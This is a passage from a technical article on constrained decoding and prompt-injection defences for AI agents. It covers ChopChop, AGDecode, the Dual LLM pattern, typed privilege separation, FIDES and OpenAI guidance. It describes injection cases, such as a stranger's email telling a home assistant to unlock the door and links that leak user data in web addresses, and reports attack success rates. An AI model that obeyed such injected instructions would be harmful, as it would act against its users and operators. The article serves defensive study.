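The constraints also apply only within the call itself, so they can't enforce a numeric limit when the model passes a variable instead of writing out the number. A hospital's constraint might forbid `dose: 5000` but permit `dose: amount`, even if an earlier line set `amount` to 5000.

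### Types inferred from the surroundings

A type limits what kind of value can appear in a given place, and the surrounding code often determines the type. *Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) applies this to database queries that contain questions for a language model, using the query to determine which answers the decoder permits. If a query compares the model's answer with a number, the decoder permits only numbers. If it compares the answer with a column of cities, the decoder permits only the cities in that column, so the model cannot write "Washington D.C." where the database has "Washington DC".

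On 1,000 questions about tables and text from Wikipedia, these constraints raised accuracy by up to 6.6 percentage points compared with less strict ways of handling types. One example in the paper is the question of whether LeBron James is older than Steph Curry. The type ensures that the model answers with a number the database can compare, but a wrong age would also satisfy the constraint.

### ChopChop: checking the programs that could still follow

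Nagy and colleagues built ChopChop to enforce rules about the meaning of a program while the model writes it. A developer supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break a rule.

Their introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and now proposes a second plus sign. ChopChop handles the proposal in four steps:

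1. It splits the text into numbers and operators. With the second plus sign, the 2 is a complete number.
2. It builds a description of every program that could start this way. There are infinitely many, so the description refers back to itself, as a recursive grammar rule does.
3. It applies the pruners, which remove programs that contain an even number or have an odd total.
4. It checks whether any program is left. Every candidate contains the number 2, so none is, and ChopChop rejects the plus sign.

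If the model proposes another 2 instead, the text becomes `1+22`. This can still grow into `1+221`, which has an even total, so ChopChop accepts the token. An ordinary grammar for sums would have accepted both tokens.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether a partial program has a valid completion, so a pruner may have to approximate. ChopChop therefore also checks the finished program and returns it only if it satisfies the rule. If this final check is reliable, the method is sound even when a pruner removes too little. However, a pruner that removes too little can let the decoder reach a dead end, which a correct mask for a context-free grammar never allows.

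### What ChopChop achieved

The researchers tested ChopChop with three code models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at five levels of randomness. In one test, the models had to rewrite ten short expressions without changing what they compute. ChopChop permitted only expressions that it could derive from the original with a list of algebraic rules, such as x + y = y + x. In the other, the models had to solve 72 programming tasks in a subset of TypeScript, and ChopChop enforced the language's type rules.

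The models often added explanations to their rewritten expressions, which counted as failures. The researchers therefore repeated that test with a prompt that asked for the code between markers. Adding up the results for all models and settings gives these success rates:

| Test | Runs | Unconstrained (%) | Grammar only (%) | ChopChop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, plain prompt | 150 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
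| Rewriting, code between markers | 150 | 17 | 26 | 83 |
| TypeScript | 1,080 | 72 | 60 | 86 |

A grammar constraint can allow incorrect output. In the grammar-only condition, CodeLlama-7B began its response with an English sentence introducing the rewritten program, and the grammar accepted it because a row of words is also valid syntax for function calls. ChopChop rejects such sentences because their words are undefined variables, and no program that uses them can be equivalent to the original. In another case, the model correctly rearranged most of a formula but left out the last term, which produced valid syntax for a different calculation.

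The TypeScript figures are weaker evidence of safety, because a program counted as a success if it compiled, whether or not it solved the task. The grammar alone did worse than no constraint because it covered only part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. An earlier tool built for TypeScript types succeeded in 96% of runs, mainly because it supports more of the language.

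A rule can also take effect too late. In one program, the model declared a variable as constant and tried to change it several lines later. ChopChop's type rules permitted the declaration but blocked the change. According to Nagy and colleagues, a model in this position typically can't recover. At best it continues with legal but useless text, such as blank space or comments, and at worst it writes deeply nested arithmetic that slows ChopChop until it times out.

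ChopChop added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama-13B takes 81 milliseconds per token on the same hardware without a constraint, so generating its TypeScript programs with ChopChop took roughly two to three times as long.

### AGDecode: asking a solver

Programs that compile can still crash. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, enforce three rules on programs in the language C: never divide by zero, never read a variable before it has a value, and never follow a null pointer, which is an address that leads nowhere. They give this unfinished program as an example:

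```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The function `malloc` tries to allocate memory and returns a null pointer if none is available. The last statement therefore fails if `num` is zero or `x` is null, and the model cannot repair it by adding anything afterwards.

AGDecode represents the unfinished program as a tree with placeholders for the parts the model hasn't written yet. Each kind of expression has rules, such as one that forbids dividing by zero. Other rules pass information through the tree, including the values of variables and the conditions the program has already tested. AGDecode translates all this into logical formulas and uses Z3, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, to check whether the placeholders can be filled so that no run of the program breaks a rule. The division would be acceptable if the program had tested `num`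 and `x` and stopped when either was unsafe.

The researchers prove that their method neither permits a violation nor blocks a valid program if the solver, Z3, always returns the correct yes or no. But Z3 sometimes runs out of time, so the developer has to choose between two modes. The conservative mode rejects the token, which still prevents violations but can block valid programs. The speculative mode accepts the token and relies on a later check to confirm the longer program.

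Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks at three levels of randomness, with a five-second limit per check. The prompt told the model to test all pointers before using them. Of about 11,800 checks, 43% rejected the token, 34% accepted it and 23% timed out. A rejection typically took one or two milliseconds, and an acceptance took one to two seconds. The timeouts alone added about a minute per program on average.

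Most timeouts came from unfinished expressions. After `arr[i`, the index could turn out to be `i`, `i + 1` or a longer name that starts with `i`, and the solver has to consider all of them. The check is much easier once the statement is complete. The researchers therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if a check fails. Their prototype could not go back, which severely limited it.

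The experiment shows that such checks can run during generation, but not how much safer the programs became. Maghera and colleagues don't report what share of programs finished without a violation or how the results compare with the unconstrained model's. The three rules also don't cover other common errors in C, such as reading past the end of an array.

One of their examples is more informative about safety rules in general. A sorting program began with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, and AGDecode later let the model write `arr[` to read from that address. When the researchers deleted the assertion, AGDecode blocked the bracket. Whether the token was permitted therefore depended on the code before it. Similarly, a rule could permit a home automation script to unlock the door only after a line that checks the alarm.

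### Safe for the owner, dangerous for a stranger

All these methods check only an output's text and the code around it, but UNLOCK_DOOR should be allowed when the owner comes home and not when a stranger asks for it. A fixed permitted set that includes the command lets the stranger in, and one that excludes it shuts the owner out.

None of the home controller's four commands is safe in every situation, so a fixed set that is always safe could contain only ways to decline.

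The maximum dose has the same weakness. A schema that caps doses at 1,000 mg prevents an order for 10,000 mg. But if the drug's limit is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, a 10 kg child should get no more than 150 mg, and the schema still permits 1,000 mg. Lowering the cap to 150 mg for everyone would leave adults without an effective dose. An attacker can exploit this gap by choosing the permitted output that does the most harm at that moment.

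### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose an adult can safely take 1,000 mg of the drug at once but no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours. A model that prescribes 1,000 mg five times in 24 hours complies with the schema each time, but the patient receives 5,000 mg. The mask restarts from the beginning of the grammar for each output, so it has no record of the earlier doses.

A grammar can enforce a limit of four doses a day if the model writes the whole day's plan as one output. It cannot enforce the limit if the prescriptions come from separate requests, or if a nurse gives a dose that the model never recorded.

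Harm can also come from a missing step. Unlocking the door for a delivery is fine, but leaving it unlocked all night is not. A grammar can require a LOCK_DOOR after every UNLOCK_DOOR within a single script. Across separate requests, constrained decoding can only forbid commands, so it can't make the controller lock the door if no further request arrives, and the system needs a timer to do that.

### Rules that use state and history

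Context and sequence are decisive objections only to a permitted set that never changes. Software can build a new one for every request, using the current state of the world and a record of past actions. For the drug, if S is the amount the patient has received in the last 24 hours and w is the patient's weight in kilograms, the limit for the next dose could be

maximum dose = min(1,000, 15 × w, 4,000 − S)

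For an 80 kg adult who has already had 3,500 mg, this gives 500 mg. For the child, it gives 150 mg, although a real rule would also need a lower daily limit for children. The software writes the result into the schema or passes it to the program that checks the dose. The home controller can likewise offer UNLOCK_DOOR only when a resident's phone is near the door.

The facts must come from a source that the person making the request can't easily fake. "It's me, I forgot my key" is part of the request, so it can't prove who is speaking. A phone near the door is better evidence, but it may be stolen.

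The record must also cover every route to the same harm. S is wrong if it leaves out doses that nurses gave by hand. The program that carries out the actions should keep the record. If the record exists only in the model's conversation, the model may summarise it badly or lose it when the conversation ends.

A correct rule can still fail because of timing. Suppose two doctors use the system at the same moment, when the patient has had 3,500 mg. Both requests get a limit of 500 mg, and the patient ends up with 4,500 mg. To prevent this, the program has to approve doses one at a time and recalculate the limit immediately before each one. The lock has a similar problem, since the resident may walk away after the mask is set but before the command runs.

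The developer also has to decide what the software should do when a fact is missing. If the scales are broken and the patient's weight w is unknown, the software should not fall back on the adult limit. If the schema has a decline branch, the software can decline and ask a nurse for the weight.

Most rules of this kind are better placed in the check at execution. That check runs last, so it uses the most recent facts, and it covers commands from the app as well as from the model. Building the same rule into the mask is still useful, because the model can then choose a suitable alternative instead of proposing a command that the lock will reject.

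### Robots

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Some policies represent each movement as a token, so a mask can exclude movements just as it excludes words. But a fixed list of permitted movements is not enough, because whether a movement is safe depends on the state at each step. "Move 10 cm to the left" may be safe in one position and break somebody's fingers in another.

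Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 10 cm away from a person's hand. The engine needs to know where the arm and the hand are, and how the arm will move after each command. It also has to allow for braking, because an arm that is moving quickly can't stop at once. If the arm moves towards the hand at speed v for a step of length t, and then brakes at a rate b, the step is safe only if the distance at the start is at least

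0.10 + v × t + v² / (2b)

With a step of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a speed of 1 metre per second requires a distance of 45 cm. At half that speed, about 21 cm is enough. When the hand is 30 cm away, the mask should therefore block the faster movement and permit the slower one.

A grammar engine applies the same test to each token, allowing it only if some permitted continuation exists. For the arm, that continuation is braking in time. But a hand can move while the arm is moving, whereas text doesn't change while the model is writing. If the hand could approach the arm at 1 metre per second, the fast movement would need another 60 cm of clearance, because the step and the braking together take 0.6 seconds. The safety of the movement then depends on the assumed speed of the hand and on how accurately the camera locates it.

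## Does output whitelisting protect against prompt injection?

Output whitelisting can stop injected instructions from reaching a model that can act on them, but an attacker can still influence which permitted value that model receives. A single wrong value can be enough to cause harm.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user or operator. It works because a language model receives its task and the material as one text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. A whitelist of final actions gives only partial protection, because an injected instruction can still trigger a permitted action. If the home controller reads the resident's email, for example, an injected instruction can make it issue UNLOCK_DOOR, which is on the list. A stronger defence applies the restriction earlier, to what a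 model that reads untrusted material can pass to a second model that chooses the actions.

### One email through two models

Suppose the home controller also handles the resident's email, so that it can prepare for deliveries and visitors. A stranger emails the resident that a parcel will arrive at 3 pm and that the assistant should unlock the front door. If the model that reads this email also operates the lock, it may unlock the door.

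The developer therefore divides the work between two models. One, the reader, processes the email but can't operate anything, while the other, the actor, operates the lock and the heating but never receives the email. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

In the first version, the reader passes on a free-text summary: "A parcel will arrive at 3 pm. The front door should be unlocked." The actor has the resident's instruction to help with deliveries and no indication that the second sentence came from a stranger, so it may well unlock the door. Even an accurate summary repeats the stranger's instruction, so the attack can work without manipulating the reader.

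In the second version, the mask lets the reader return only DELIVERY, VISITOR, BILL or OTHER, the reject option for emails that fit none of the other categories. Even if the injected text takes complete control of the reader, the reader can still return only one of these four labels. The actor receives DELIVERY, not the stranger's sentence, and follows the developer's rule for deliveries, which might be to notify the resident.

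*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and enums. The reader can combine several of them in one message, and the schema limits the length of any list. When the actor has to pass on text without reading it, such as a meeting description, it handles only a variable name, and ordinary software inserts the text later. The grammar must come from a party the developer trusts, because an enum is safe only if someone has vetted every string in it, and because a grammar can also block refusals.

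### How much can an attacker still send?

Information theory puts a limit on what can get through. If the reader can produce N different outputs, each message carries at most

C = log₂ N bits

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this capacity to bound how much a manipulated model can leak in one message. Later processing can't increase that amount, so the actor can't learn more about the email than the reader's output contained.

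| Reader's output | Possible values | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 |
| Four-value category | 4 | 2 |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 |
| 20 characters, each a letter or a space | 27²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸ | about 95 |

The last row is calculated for 20 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, which gives 20 × log₂ 27 ≈ 95 bits. Twenty characters are enough for a short instruction, such as "unlock the door now", while 2 bits can only select one of four words that the developer wrote.

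The same calculation applies to secrets. A four-digit entry code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. A field with four allowed values carries at most 2 bits per message, so it would need at least seven messages to reveal the code, but a 20-character text field could reveal it in one. Capacity adds up over messages and over the entries of a list, so the developer should limit the number of both. Numeric fields also need a limited range, because a number of unlimited size can carry unlimited information, even if it can't express an instruction, as Jacob and colleagues argue.

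However, an attacker can do harm through a channel with very little capacity. Two bits are enough to choose among the home controller's four commands. If the reader's enum contained those commands and the actor carried out whatever it received, an attacker who controlled the reader could issue any of them.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system whose security rules account for how much information a piece of data can carry. FIDES labels each piece of data with its source and type, so a rule can let a true-or-false value from an untrusted email influence an action while blocking free text from the same email. They argue that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. That is reasonable for the question "Does this email ask for a meeting?", but if the question is "Should I unlock the door?", an attacker who controls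 that one bit can get the door unlocked.

### Agents with fixed actions

Fixed types are one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from decisions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs and apply them to ten imagined products. Four of the designs show how the restrictions differ:

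| Design | What injected text in outside data can still change | What the system gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | nothing, because the model never reads the data | reacting to the results of its actions |
| Plan first, then execute | the contents of an action, such as the text of an email | changing the plan after reading something |
| One reader per document | the result for that document | tasks that it can't divide by document |
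| Two models with variables | the contents of the variables | decisions that depend on those contents |

An action selector turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the action's output. A shop's chatbot, for example, might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. The original home controller works the same way, as long as only residents can talk to it. The design is safe because it does so little, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant that searches a computer for files by topic would lose most of the benefit of a language model if it were limited to fixed commands.

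The one-reader-per-document design suits an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An injection in one file can cause that file to be wrongly marked as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files or make the agent send them to a stranger.

Some tasks need a combination of designs. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A reader first returns true or false, and the planning model sees that value. If it is true, a second call extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the calendar program uses without showing it to the planning model. An attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't make the agent do anything else.

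Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, by whether the agent had to read the data before it could choose its actions. It had to in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the tasks in banking and workplace chat. For most office work, a developer can therefore hide untrusted text from the planning model completely. Fixed types are useful mainly for tasks where the choice of actions depends on the data.

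A strict format can still allow many different outputs. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a reader convert outside documentation into a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. But 30 letters or spaces can carry about 143 bits, far more than an enum, so this protection depends on injected text being hard to fit into the format.

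### When the attacker picks a permitted value

An attacker who wants the category DELIVERY can send a convincing fake delivery notice without injecting any instructions. If the developer's rule for deliveries unlocks the porch, the attacker gets in. The model may even have classified the email correctly, since the false claim is in the email itself.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about invoices. An attacker who can trick the reader into accepting a file as an invoice could have sent a realistic invoice instead. The restriction reduces prompt injection to ordinary fraud, which is an improvement, but fraud can still cost a company a lot of money.

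Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from the attacks they claim to prevent. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) acknowledges the same gap in its method, which accepts a correctly formatted payment address even if it belongs to the wrong person.

The best protection is to decide what each value can trigger as if an attacker had chosen it. If DELIVERY only sends a notification, a false one wastes a few seconds. If it has to open the porch, the program needs outside facts to distinguish a real delivery from a false one, so it can first check the shop's order records for a parcel due that day.

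OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends the same approach and compares an agent to a customer service employee. Some customers will deceive the employee, so the company's software limits the refunds any customer can get. OpenAI argues that filters can't replace such limits, because recognising a well-written injection is as hard as recognising a lie. One attack outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

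### Attack success and lost usefulness

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without their defence. The shopping agent chooses a product on a site where anyone can write a review. Its reader gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score. The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email and receives only time slots from a fixed list. The bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug from a list, along with file and line numbers.

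| Agent | Successful attacks, undefended (%) | Successful attacks, defended (%) | Tasks completed, undefended (%) | Tasks completed, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7 | 0 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Calendar | 63.0 | 0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Bug fixing | 98.9 | 0 | 68.3 | 45.0 |

The first two agents lost no measurable usefulness, although a test with 100 meetings could miss a loss of a few points. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks, because bug reports explain problems in ordinary language and the restricted message leaves the explanation out. It also used the newest of the models, GPT-5.2, so a capable model did not make the defence unnecessary. (The injected instruction only asked it to create an unrelated file, which may have seemed harmless enough to follow.)

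No injected attack succeeded in the tests, and this follows from the design, because no wording can turn a number or a time slot into an instruction. The researchers used only one injected text for each agent, which would otherwise be a serious weakness, since real attackers adapt to a defence. But the tests didn't count attacks that use false values, such as an email that suggests times the sender never intends to keep. The shopping agent has some protection against these, because one dishonest review can barely move the median of ten, but a product with two reviews is much easier to manipulate.

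Yu and colleagues tested a looser version of the idea on AgentDojo. Before the agent uses a tool, the model states which data it expects, in what format and within what limits. It then extracts only the matching data from the result. For long texts, such as an email the user wants summarised, a second step removes passages that trigger further tool calls. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack they tried, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

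| Model | Successful attacks, undefended (%) | Successful attacks, defended (%) | Tasks completed, undefended (%) | Tasks completed, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5 | 0.5 | 61.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2 | 0 | 49.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8 | 0.1 | 83.5 | 45.4 |

These losses of usefulness are large, almost half of all completed tasks for Qwen3-32B. The defence also offers no guarantee, because the format is specified in the prompt but not enforced by a mask. With gpt-oss-120b, 4.5% of attacks still succeeded when extraction was used without the second step, and the agent completed 54.6% of its tasks. In a much simpler defence, the model selects the tools it needs before it reads anything. With that defence, 5.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 65.0% of its tasks. Selecting tools in advance looks like the better choice for an agent whose mistakes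 do little harm.

Does the format do the work in these systems, or the separation of the two models? Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested each on its own. Their agent summarised emails and also had a tool for sending them. They started with 22,899 attacks from a public competition, of which 649 succeeded against GPT-5-mini, and ran those 649 against three defences:

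| Defence | Successful attacks (of 649) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that writes its summary as JSON | 92 | 14.2 |
| Two agents, of which the reader can't send email | 2 | 0.3 |
| Two agents with a JSON summary between them | 0 | 0 |

Separation mattered far more than format, but the JSON format was weak because it included free-text fields for the summary and suggested actions. Injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full system but had no effect there, perhaps partly because a request to summarise emails gives the second agent no reason to send one. Cheng and Tsao warn that attacks designed for this format might be more effective, but they tested none. They also report no figures for usefulness.

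The 14.2% figure probably also makes JSON look more effective than it is. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because each had succeeded once, but model outputs vary from run to run, so some of those attacks would have failed on a second run even without a defence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o. FIDES reduced this to zero by hiding untrusted text in variables and blocking sensitive actions once the planning model had read such text. This result is therefore evidence for hiding text and checking actions, but it is little evidence for or against enums. The unprotected agent completed between 70% and 99% of its tasks, depending on the area, and the protected one completed between 41% and 59%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the protected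 agent completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

### OpenAI's advice on connecting agents

In systems with many agents, an injection can spread through the messages the agents send each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction hidden in a database passes from one agent to another. The paper builds on CaMeL, a version of the Dual LLM pattern in which the trusted model writes its plan as a Python program before any model reads the untrusted data. If one agent in a chain may send free text, its messages can carry an injected instruction, however strictly the other agents' outputs are restricted.

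OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends structured outputs between agents, such as enums, fixed schemas and required field names. It says these eliminate the free-form channels that attackers use to smuggle instructions or data. The guide advises developers to extract only specific fields from outside material and never let untrusted data directly drive an agent's behaviour. It also recommends keeping untrusted text out of developer messages, which take precedence over user messages, and having users approve every operation of certain external tools, even reading data.

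OpenAI adds that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but "don't fully remove" it. Part of the remaining risk comes from the advice itself, because the three kinds of structure it lists don't protect equally well. An enum blocks free-form text, but a fixed schema with a free-text field lets it through, as the summaries in Cheng and Tsao's test demonstrate. A required field name restricts only the name. Developers who follow the guide should therefore check the type of every field passed between agents.

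### Links that carry data out

An injected instruction can also try to send private data out of the system by putting it in a web address. When an agent opens a link, the website receives the full address, which can contain an email address or the title of a document. The agent may open the link in the background, for example to load an image, so the user may never notice.

The obvious whitelist is a list of trusted websites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other sites, so checking the first site doesn't establish where the request ends up. People also visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through.

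OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate program explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds in an index. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent can automatically open any address already in the index, because an address that was public before the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's data. If the address isn't in the index, the system either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and asks whether to open it.

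This is a whitelist with a way to decline, and it is far too long for a person to review. It works because the developer doesn't have to judge each entry. The index only has to show that the address didn't come from the user's conversation.

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. It does not promise that the page is truthful or free of harmful instructions and attempts to manipulate the user. Because a page that passes the check can still contain a prompt injection, an agent that also has access to a lock or a bank account should have a separate reader process the page and accept only values of fixed types from that reader.
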